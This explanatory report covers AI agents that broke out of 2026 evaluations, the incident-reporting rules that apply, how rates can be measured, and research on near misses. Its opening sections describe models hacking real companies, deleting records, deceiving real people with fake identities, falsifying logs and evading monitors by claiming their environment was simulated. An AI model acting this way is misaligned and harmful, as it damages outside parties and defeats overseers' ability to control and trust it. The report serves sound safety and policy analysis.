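- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
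- An internal research model broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties, then stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

According to SecurityWeek, the Opus 4.6 session ended only when the model had used up its computing budget, after it had read one person's private information. These four events were contained incidents at best, not near misses, because outsiders lost data and control of their systems.

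Anthropic investigated three of the incidents by re-running the models from points in the original transcripts, sometimes with altered evidence. Clues that the attack was unauthorised made Opus 4.7 much less likely to continue. The internal research model kept attacking in most of its reruns, so its decision to stop in the original incident may have been luck. Mythos 5 continued even when the researchers made it clearer that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the proof was unmistakable. Anthropic had at first seen the incidents more as operational failures, but after these tests it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

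The company's searches also show how much a rate depends on what counts as an opportunity. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have had internet access. It found three incidents involving six runs, or one run in 23,500. A later search covered 481 million transcripts of many kinds. It found four incidents, including those three, and nothing else as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million.

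Neither figure measures the model's propensity to attack, since most of those runs gave it no reason to do so. When Anthropic recreated such a situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. The figures of one in 69 million and 80 per cent can both be accurate, because the second applies only when a model has both the opportunity and the motive.

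### Visa applications and a false murder tip

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed another group of events in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Models had exploited a basic software flaw, worked around access restrictions or submitted sensitive forms on real websites. The company judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the four test incidents.

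In one case, agents submitted 20 applications for US visas on the State Department's website. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the applications were incomplete and that the agents had turned to the live site after their practice environments failed to load. *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they filed one in May and nineteen in August, and that officials had processed none when the problem came to light. If a single fault led to all nineteen August applications, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to nineteen.

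In the other case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The tip could have wasted police time and perhaps created a false lead in a murder case. The assignment made something like this likely, so the tip reveals more about the test's design than about the model.

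The best-documented cases compare as follows:

| Case | What the agents were trying to do | Barriers that failed | What stopped it | Harm done or near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Find out how to cheat on a test | Internet restriction, separation of agents, server controls, response to the June alert, Hugging Face's defences | Many runs ended together for unknown reasons, then Hugging Face shut out the rest | Agents took private data, code and credentials, and tried to change Hugging Face's code |
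| Anthropic's four tests | Complete a mock attack | Internet restriction, the models' judgement, the victims' defences | One model stopped itself and another ran out of computing budget | Agents took data, deleted records and spread a malicious package to 15 systems |
| Visa applications | Complete practice tasks | Practice environments, the models' judgement about when to stop | Officials had not processed the forms | Wasted official time |
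| False police tip | Carry out invented tasks on web pages | Separation from real websites, the model's judgement | The website's spam marking | A false lead in a murder investigation |

### Propensity, capability, containment and detection

A single incident can be strong evidence about one of these and almost none about another. The visa forms are no evidence of whether a model could defeat a security system, since anybody can submit a web form, but they do add to the evidence about propensity. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its October disclosure as "persistence", in which a model that can't complete its task works around a restriction instead of stopping. OpenAI uses the same word for agents that rarely gave up on impossible tasks. The trait therefore appears in two companies' models, and in work as different as hacking and filling in forms.

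The Hugging Face attack is the strongest evidence about capability. The agents found and combined previously unknown software flaws. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's infrastructure to having administrator-level access in several parts. METR judged that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents risked their own chances of passing the test to run experiments for the group. Evaluating one agent at a time would miss this cooperation, and would probably underestimate what the same model can do when it runs as thousands of copies.

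Containment failed in two ways. OpenAI's agents defeated barriers that the company had in place, whereas Anthropic's four tests lacked a central barrier from the start. A missing barrier is easier to fix, and it is weak evidence about whether the model could have beaten a real one. In several cases, the barrier that finally held belonged to an outside party, such as Hugging Face's security team or the police website's spam marking.

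The companies did worst on detection. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. The earliest of the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July had gone unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to the company from the office of US Rep. Casar. Anthropic did not find a fourth incident, from January, until August. These cases came to light mainly because people went back and looked, so the public list for 2026 is probably incomplete.

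Better monitoring would have helped. OpenAI had a system that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that its current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. However, staff also received the June alert and let the run continue. Anthropic tested similar new monitors on its own incidents and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors treated this as true.

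### Faulty tests or a general tendency?

One view is that these incidents mainly reflect badly designed tests. OpenAI calls its case an "outlier scenario" that required an unusual combination of impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents. OpenAI had also switched off protections that its customers' versions have. It later found in experiments that the instructions and software around its public products could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has since removed live web access from its internal evaluations.

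The other view is that the tests exposed a tendency the models would also show elsewhere. Events in early July support this view. After OpenAI repaired the server, agents found another way onto the internet within about a day of the restart. OpenAI's review of one training run behind the main model also showed that probing outside the permitted limits became more common as training went on. In some cases, the training process rewarded this probing.

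Mythos 5's behaviour in a test by the UK AI Security Institute is also hard to explain as the result of a misconfiguration, because the institute had given the model internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model's unauthorised actions included using fake identities to deceive real people and trying to plant malicious code, according to Liu and Gold's *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*. The institute had lowered the model's safeguards, so the case does not show what a customer's version would do.

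Other developers have had similar incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Both developers confirmed the cases. Agents at Trajectory Labs also probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. One faulty test can't explain that many incidents, but estimating how common the behaviour is would also require the number of runs.

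The two views are partly about different things. A faulty test gives a model an opportunity or a temptation to break the rules, and the model's tendencies determine how often it does. The evidence fits a real tendency to break rules that faulty tests made much more visible. If the tests were the whole explanation, clearer evidence that the environment was real should have stopped Mythos 5 far more often than it did.

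The strength of this tendency in ordinary use remains uncertain. If OpenAI's hundredfold reduction had applied to the 1,200 agents on the message board, about 12 would have remained. Those few might never have found one another, or one might have got out alone. The evidence on the trend is also mixed. OpenAI saw rule-breaking rise during training, while Anthropic found that biased reasoning had generally declined in its successive public models.

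### Had earlier evaluations predicted the breach?

Evaluators had predicted the kind of behaviour, but not its scale. By May 2026, METR had reported that agents often broke constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks. Anthropic's pre-release reports had described models that searched for users' credentials or rationalised conduct they had earlier called unethical. ExploitGym also estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs could not be exploited in the intended way. Together, these findings gave reason to expect that many agents in the July tests would cheat.

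It was much harder to expect hundreds of agents to organise and attack another company. METR had also reported on cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent of the agents involved. Even a perfect evaluation of Sol would have missed the main model, an internal prototype used by a small number of OpenAI staff. Studying agents one at a time would not have shown the effect of the message board either. OpenAI's own precursor events were better predictors than any published evaluation, because they involved the same environment, the same server and agents already working together.

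Anthropic states that its pre-release testing did not reveal misalignment this severe. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave conflicting evidence about whether the environment was real and could not be solved within the permitted limits. It has since added such tests and used them to measure the rate of about 30 per cent for its newer models. But those models took harmful actions only after stating, this time correctly, that their environment was simulated. Their rate on the real internet could therefore be higher or lower.

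## Which AI near misses are reported, and can the records give a rate?

Most of what the public knows about the 2026 incidents comes from companies that chose what to disclose and when. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and then emailed a general public inbox. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) treats the case as a sign of a gap in the rules, since no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agent has broken into someone else's systems. Three US states and the European Union require some reports, but mostly of events that have done serious harm.

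### What must companies report?

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents". The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, point out that all three laws define the term identically. It covers four kinds of event:

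- Somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm. The threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage.
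- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. It doesn't count if this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

Deception is the only kind of incident that can qualify without harm. An escape attempt that fails, or one that succeeds but hurts nobody, qualifies only if the model also deceived its developer.

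The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers can sign the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they comply. The code gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must also report patterns of near misses, but only those that seem connected to a serious incident.

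| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Does an event without harm count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public safety authority in the 24-hour cases | Only some cases of deception |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | State authorities | Only some cases of deception |
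| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | Generally not, though cybersecurity breaches are disputed |
| US agencies' October 2026 practices | Control incident or control near-miss | Voluntary | NIST, NSA and CISA | Yes |
| White House task force's October 2026 statement | Incident involving a developer's model | Immediately | Federal officials | Apparently, since a harmless case prompted the statement |

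Legal reporting deadlines usually start when a company discovers an incident, so they don't make detection faster. In July, for example, an Anthropic model sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. The company detected it in late September and told the police in early October, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). A 72-hour rule could have shortened the wait after detection, but not the two months before it.

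### Did the Hugging Face breach qualify?

Arnold and Llerena examined this question in July 2026, soon after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible for the breach. Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, so the breach could qualify only as deception. They concluded that each part of the definition of deception was open to argument.

The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information, which may count as deceiving the developer. But they may just have been using every means available to solve the task, and in July no public evidence showed whether they had tried to hide their actions. METR later found that some agents had falsified their records, which makes deception more plausible. Lawyers could still disagree about whether trying to fool an automated scorer counts as getting around OpenAI's monitoring.

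The exception for tests probably did not apply. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, but OpenAI had not designed it to provoke deception or an attack on a real company.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the incident materially increase catastrophic risk. The breach showed considerable skill at hacking without human help, but Arnold and Llerena considered it far from an event that kills dozens of people. Someone who already expected agents to behave this way could honestly conclude that the breach did not raise the risk at all. Two companies with the same incident could therefore disagree about what it implies, and so about whether they have to report it.

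Arnold and Llerena object that governments collect reports to find out whether an incident reveals deception or greater risk, but these laws make the developer answer that question before it has to report anything. Even a compulsory report needs to contain only a little more than a date and a short summary. It could leave out how hard the test environment was to escape and whether the company had seen similar events before. OpenAI had seen two months of precursors, and it probably did not have to report any of them.

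OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report at all. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. Fischer and Presta add that no escape so far has clearly met the threshold in the US state laws.

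### The voluntary federal channel

The practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 cover far more events but are voluntary. The three practices on reporting are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Hoefer explains that the agencies have created channels for companies to report near misses as well as incidents.

The agencies also want companies to decide in advance which signs indicate a control incident or near miss, because a company can't report a near miss that its staff haven't recognised as one. They want companies to choose a way to score severity and give outsiders a way to report problems, too. This preparation could have helped OpenAI, whose leaders did not know in July about the message board that staff had noticed in May. But the agencies list severity scores as an area for future work, so two companies could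 score the same escape differently.

After Anthropic disclosed in October that its agents had filed visa applications on a government website, the Trump administration's AI task force said that developers must disclose and remedy such incidents. Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the task force called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

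The task force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. That period ends in mid-February 2027. At the October meeting, the task force also put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the reporting process. Michael described progress on national reporting standards at a meeting on 12 November, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the task force and company leaders agreed deadlines on 3 December for four goals of a separate, nonbinding accord. One goal is for the companies to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December.

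Until the reporting standards exist, developers have to decide for themselves what counts as an incident. Wheatley (2026) reports in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* that in September OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, along with six more incidents. If each company writes its own definition, outsiders can't reliably compare one company's count with another's.

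Other basic questions are open. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May, and the agency announced its summary in November in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The summary still lists information sharing as future work, along with how to divide responsibilities among developers, the companies that deploy their models, and users.

### Should companies have to report near misses?

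According to Hoefer, the AI governance think tank GovAI recommends extending reporting regimes to near misses and finding ways to encourage early, candid reports. A May issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, instead proposes limiting compulsory reporting to events above a carefully defined threshold. Companies would share information about precursors and most near misses voluntarily. The Forum's members have had an agreement to share such information since March 2025, covering flaws in their models, threats to those models and dangerous capabilities.

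The Forum's main concern is that if the definition of an incident is too broad, officials may receive so many reports that they miss the serious ones. The tower alarm before the 2025 collision in Washington shows that people stop responding to warnings that are usually trivial. AI could make this problem much worse. If an agent tries to leave its network once in 1,000 runs, a company that runs it 10 million times a year would have about 10,000 attempts to report. A definition that is too vague is also a problem, because companies will interpret it differently and their reports won't be comparable.

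Instead of 10,000 separate documents, officials could collect a quarterly count of routine attempts that the first barrier stops, together with the number of runs and the methods the agents used. They could reserve individual reports for agents that got past a control or used a new method. Arnold and Llerena make similar suggestions, including periodic reports and permission for companies to combine and anonymise cases. They would base reporting on the events most likely to change people's understanding of the risk, such as unexpected behaviour or a failed safeguard. By that standard, a detailed report on the first escape through a package server would be more useful than one on the fiftieth.

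Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, warns that a definition can also be too complicated, because damage can continue while a company decides whether an event qualifies. Apollo proposes that developers notify the government within 24 hours of discovering an incident that threatens national security. The Forum worries that deadlines may force companies to report before they understand what happened. A short notice followed by a full report would largely address both concerns. OpenAI has since admitted that it should have given Australia its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

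A better argument for the Forum's position is that companies will say less to one another if every admission may create a legal duty to report. But voluntary reporting also discourages candour, because a company that discloses its near misses attracts more scrutiny than a rival that keeps quiet. A rule that applied to every company would remove much of this disadvantage and prevent the low participation that weakened the voluntary reporting system for US railways.

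A duty to report can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena give the example of a law that requires a report only when a risk assessment finds something. Unless the law also sets minimum standards for the assessment, a company can most easily avoid having to report by assessing less.

Fear of civil claims probably deters companies from reporting more than fear of prosecution does. The main US hacking law requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and Fischer and Presta note that this is hard to apply when an AI agent acts by itself. Hoefer points out that a useful report sets out what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is what a plaintiff would want to prove. Aviation deals with a similar conflict by barring the regulator from using most near-miss reports as evidence for enforcement. An AI law could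 likewise protect the report while still allowing claims against the company based on other evidence.

Companies also need to trust whoever receives the reports. Aviation's reports go to NASA, which has no power over pilots. One of the three bodies behind the October practices is NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, and the request has raised concerns about the centre's independence. A company may hesitate to tell the centre about an embarrassing near miss if the staff's political superiors may soon read about it.

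Some secrecy is necessary, because a detailed report can reveal trade secrets or an unrepaired software flaw, but too much makes the reports useless. Some state laws restrict how far a state can share what it learns about companies' internal use of their models, though Arnold and Llerena argue that federal officials may need this information. The voluntary exchange among the Forum's members is also limited. It may help them fix their models, but the public can't use it to judge the risk, and the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments when it published its brief.

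The Forum is therefore right that companies should not have to write a formal report about every anomaly, but near misses should still be collected in a form that takes less work. Compulsory counts, combined with confidential, legally protected accounts of the most informative cases, would meet most of the Forum's objections. The case for such a rule does not depend on the models being cunning. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames the recent escapes on faulty test environments that long-standing security standards could have prevented, and still sees a case for Congress to require incident reports.

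### What an incident count measures

A count of reported incidents depends on how dangerous each use is, how much people use the systems, and what share of incidents people notice and report. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, warn that users of incident databases can't separate these three factors using the count alone. Press attention affects the share of incidents reported, because databases such as the AI Incident Database rely heavily on news stories. After one famous escape, journalists may cover minor escapes that they would have ignored a year earlier.

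Suppose that AI agents escape from their test environments as follows:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1 million | 10 million |
| Escapes per run | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Actual escapes | 100 | 500 |
| Share that companies report | 10% | 20% |
| Reported escapes | 10 | 100 |

Reports have risen tenfold, although each run is half as likely to end in an escape. Dividing reports by runs gives one reported escape per 100,000 runs in both years, so an analyst would think nothing had changed. The analyst also needs to know that companies reported twice as large a share of escapes in the second year.

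The number of reports may rise in 2027, when two more state laws take effect and the federal reporting process may begin. An increase could simply mean that more companies have to report.

The share of escapes that is currently reported is unknown. Johnson reports that some researchers at the leading AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer of 2026. A public list of 20 escapes would cover 10 per cent of the total if there were 200, but only 0.5 per cent if there were 4,000.

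The threshold for reporting can distort a record even if every company obeys the law. Suppose there are 1,000 escapes, of which 10 cause harm. If companies report only the harmful ones, every escape in the record will have caused harm. If they also volunteer 90 of the harmless ones, 10 per cent of the recorded escapes will have caused harm, when the true figure is 1 per cent. A record that leaves out most of the harmless escapes can't be used to estimate how likely an escape is to cause harm.

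### A test on self-driving cars

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check an incident database against better data. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and the cars' mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared the state's collision reports with the AI Incident Database, which contained 75 incidents involving such cars between July 2014 and February 2025.

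They first compared the monthly counts from 2019 onwards. The database had at most 4 incidents in a month, while the state had up to 22 collisions. The correlation was only 0.12, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. News stories often appear late, so the researchers also tried shifting one series by up to six months. The highest correlation, with a two-month shift, was 0.20 and not statistically significant.

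They then used a set of rules to assign each month to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", where endemic means that incidents have become routine. They did this once with the database and once with the state's reports. The two classifications agreed in 15.3 per cent of months. Some agreement would occur by luck, in this case in 9.7 per cent of months. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

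(15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The kappa was 0.062, so the database's phase for a month matched the phase in the official record only slightly more often than chance would produce.

The poor agreement is slightly weaker evidence against the database than it looks. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months compared, so the rules put those months in a phase called "no evidenced occurrence". The state recorded at least one collision every month, so its reports never produced that phase, and the two classifications could agree in at most 39 months. They agreed in 13, compared with about 8 expected by chance. The two sources also count different things, since a scraped bumper is a collision but rarely makes the news. The database may therefore be better at recording serious crashes than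 the kappa suggests. The paper also doesn't explain why the dates it gives for the 85 months span only 74.

The mileage figures show why exposure matters. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the monthly number of incidents was almost flat, while the number per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues conclude that more driving, rather than more dangerous driving, explains the number of incidents. But the fall in the rate was not statistically significant. If the true rate had been constant, chance would have produced a trend at least this strong about 27 per cent of the time. The data therefore don't establish whether the cars became safer or stayed the same.

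The researchers also tried reading the database as experts would, without the official figures. They could see that the self-driving company Waymo arrived in 2016, and that its competitor Cruise expanded in 2022 and withdrew after an accident in 2023. This method is useful for learning when companies put more cars on the road, but it doesn't measure the danger per mile. The test was also easy because the researchers already knew the industry's history.

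There is no official count of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. Abraham and colleagues estimated their use from the popularity of eight software tools on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and used Google search data to adjust for public attention. Reported deepfake incidents surged in 2023, but the adjusted figures had already risen in March 2022, which is a plausible early warning. However, GitHub bookmarks may include programmers who never make a deepfake and miss criminals who make thousands.

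Weak statistics can still attract wide attention. Abraham and colleagues describe a post on the AI Incident Database's blog that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* ran a headline about fraud on an industrial scale and attributed the finding to a study.

### What would a rate require?

No public source on AI agents has both features of the Californian system, a duty to report every event of a certain kind and a measure of use. To calculate how often agents escape, for example, an analyst would need at least:

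- **A fixed definition of an escape.** It should specify whether 20 copies that use the same gap count as one escape or as twenty.
- **The number of opportunities.** These are the runs in which an agent had a route out and some reason to use it. Companies should give separate figures for each model and for runs with and without safeguards.
- **Every escape found in those same runs.** The count should include the harmless ones and explain how the company searched for them.
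- **An estimate of how many escapes the search missed.** Otherwise, a company with poor monitoring will appear to have safe agents.
- **The date of each escape as well as the date of the report.** In the data on self-driving cars, the average delay between the two was 170 days, long enough to move many incidents into the wrong year.

To estimate the conditional probability of harm as well, the analyst would need to know how far each agent got and what stopped it.

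Companies can estimate how many escapes they miss by planting known examples in their logs and checking how many their monitors find. They can also compare two monitors that work in different ways. Suppose one finds 40 escapes and the other finds 30, with 20 in common. The second monitor found half of the first one's 40, so it probably finds about half of all escapes. Since it found 30, the total is probably about 60. Together, the monitors found 50, so they probably missed about 10. This assumes that the monitors' mistakes are independent. If an agent can hide from both in the same way, the true total will be higher.

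Even complete data will leave a wide range of plausible rates when escapes are rare. If a company finds 2 independent escapes in a million runs and has missed none, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 7 per million. With 20 escapes, the range would be about 12 to 31 per million. A change from 2 escapes one year to 4 the next, with the same number of runs, is therefore very weak evidence that the agents have become more dangerous.

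Records can still be useful without a rate. One well-documented escape proves that an agent can get past a particular barrier, and a count of confirmed escapes sets a minimum for the true number. Hoefer adds that a collection of reports can reveal which controls fail repeatedly and which safeguards catch the failures. This may be enough for an engineer to decide what to repair.

Anthropic's searches of its own transcripts come closer to giving a rate than any public database does, because the company reported both how many transcripts it searched and how many incidents it found. It has not yet published how many of those runs offered a real opportunity for a break-in, or how many break-ins its search would have missed.

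## Why do people often find near misses reassuring?

Even with a complete record of close calls, people often interpret a close call as a success. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University have studied this tendency since the 2000s. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they argued that organisations find it harder to learn from events in which chance averted a failure than from obvious failures.

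### A lucky manager

In their first experiment, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a fictional project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen later described the story in a *Harvard Business Review* article, *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011). Because time is short, the manager skips a peer review and doesn't investigate a possible design flaw in an unmanned spacecraft. In one version, the mission goes well. In another, the flaw causes a problem after launch, but the spacecraft can still send data because the sun happens to be in the right place. In the third, the sun is in the wrong place and the mission fails.

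Participants rated the manager who had a near miss about as highly as the successful one, and rated both differently from the manager whose mission failed. This is hard to defend, because the manager made the same decisions each time and only the position of the sun separated the near miss from the failure. Participants could reasonably judge the successful manager more kindly, since they had no evidence in that case that the flaw mattered. The near miss was such evidence, yet it hardly affected their ratings.

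Pilots make similar judgements. PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* describes a study in which 142 pilots read stories about people who took off in doubtful weather without being qualified to fly on instruments. The pilots judged close calls much like flights that had ended safely. Their profession has collected near misses for decades, so familiarity with the idea evidently doesn't prevent the error.

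### The same odds, a different feeling

Dillon and Tinsley's next experiments tested whether near misses also change what people do. In the version described in the 2011 article, participants operated a rover on Mars and had to decide whether to drive it through a severe dust storm. They all knew that driving carried a 40 per cent chance of catastrophic wheel failure. One group also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About three-quarters of that group chose to drive, compared with 13 per cent of the others. Screenshots published with the 2008 paper show that both groups saw the same failure data and that the near-miss group got only one extra paragraph.

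Dillon and Tinsley explain the result by distinguishing calculated risk, which is the statistical chance of failure (40 per cent in the rover task), from felt risk, which is how dangerous the situation seems. People in the near-miss group could still state the odds but worried less about them. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that people calculate risk by applying rules but feel it through association, so that a dust storm reminds them of a rover that drove out of one undamaged.

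The effect also appears with more familiar dangers. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found that people, even those with a special interest in risk, were less likely to buy flood insurance if they had information about an earlier near miss. Participants were also less willing to evacuate a house that had survived previous hurricanes. The researchers concluded that people "simply felt differently about the initial probabilities that were given" (quoted in Sundali, Safford and Croson, 2012, *The impact of near-miss events on betting behavior*).

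Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, attributes the riskier choices to base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how often something generally happens and too much to the case at hand. In this explanation, the rover's operators focus on their own rover's history and neglect the 40 per cent, whereas in Dillon and Tinsley's explanation they accept the 40 per cent but fear it less.

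Some people may also feel that they are on a lucky streak. Sundali and colleagues describe an experiment by Wohl and Enzle in which some players of a simulated roulette game narrowly avoided a big loss and others narrowly missed a big win. Those who escaped the loss felt luckier and bet significantly more in the next game.

Averages can hide opposite reactions, though. Sundali and colleagues analysed the bets of about 36 people playing roulette in a Nevada casino. In their study, a "near miss" is a bet close to the winning number, so it means nearly winning rather than narrowly avoiding harm. After a near miss, some players became more likely to bet on the same number again, and others less likely.

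### Resilient and vulnerable near misses

People can see the same close call as proof that the system held (a resilient near miss) or as a disaster that almost happened (a vulnerable one). Dillon's *Close encounters* gives the example of a house that survives a mudslide because trees happen to shield it. Its owner may conclude that the house is safe from mudslides, or that it would have been destroyed if the trees had grown a few metres to one side.

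In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) tested how the two readings affect decisions. Their scenarios involved evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People with information about a resilient near miss took fewer precautions than people with no near-miss information. Emphasizing how the earlier event had almost caused harm counteracted this effect.

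The risk communication consultant Peter Sandman (2014) summarises the research as showing that people who hear about a vulnerable near miss are about as likely to take precautions as people who hear about none. Describing a near miss in alarming terms therefore seems to remove false reassurance without making people much more cautious.

Dillon believes that near misses change people's sense of an event's danger and consequences, but not their estimate of how likely it is. This would explain why repeating the odds may not help. A homeowner who already accepts that a storm has a 1 in 10 chance of flooding the house learns nothing from hearing the figure again.

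Evidence from real hurricanes is less clear. In 1996, people in South Carolina evacuated before Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. Dillon describes research by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, which found that these unnecessary evacuations played only a minor part in people's decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. But these people had taken precautions the first time, so they had learned that a forecast could be wrong, whereas someone who stayed home unharmed would have learned that staying seemed safe.

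In *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events*, Dillon, Tinsley and colleagues also studied reactions to terrorist attacks that nearly succeeded, using a field study and two laboratory experiments. These attacks alarmed people at first, but concern about similar attacks then declined, as it does after successful attacks. It declined partly because people came to think that the failed attack had been less close to succeeding.

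Some loss of concern is reasonable if months pass without another attempt. The change in how people remember the attack is harder to justify. If a bomb failed because of a loose wire, people have no reason to think a year later that it was less close to exploding than it seemed on the day, unless investigators have discovered something new.

### How organisations get used to warnings

An organisation can go through the same process over many years. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called it the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart after launch in 1986. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, although the design did not allow for this. Each time, engineers studied the damage, decided the seals still had enough margin, and came to regard that amount of damage as acceptable.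 Vaughan's explanation doesn't require anyone to be reckless, since the engineers were following their procedures.

NASA repeated the pattern with the foam insulation on the shuttle's fuel tank. The design rules did not permit foam to come off, but the board that investigated the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* found that foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the 79 flights with usable images. Most pieces did only minor damage, and managers came to see foam as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, a large piece hit one of the booster rockets, but NASA kept flying. In January 2003, foam from the same part of the tank struck *Columbia*'s left wing, and the shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

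The harmless strikes were evidence of safety, but much weaker evidence than they must have seemed. If each flight that lost foam had a 5 per cent chance of disaster, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance that 60 such flights would all avoid disaster. A 5 per cent risk per flight would be intolerable for a crewed vehicle. Many of the flights had also lost only small pieces of foam, so they provided little evidence of what a large piece could do.

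Leaders can make staff more likely to notice such warnings. Design World describes research, co-written by Madsen, that used NASA's records of anomalies on unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010. People were better at recognizing near misses when leaders emphasized safety more relative to goals such as efficiency, and when the project's significance was clear.

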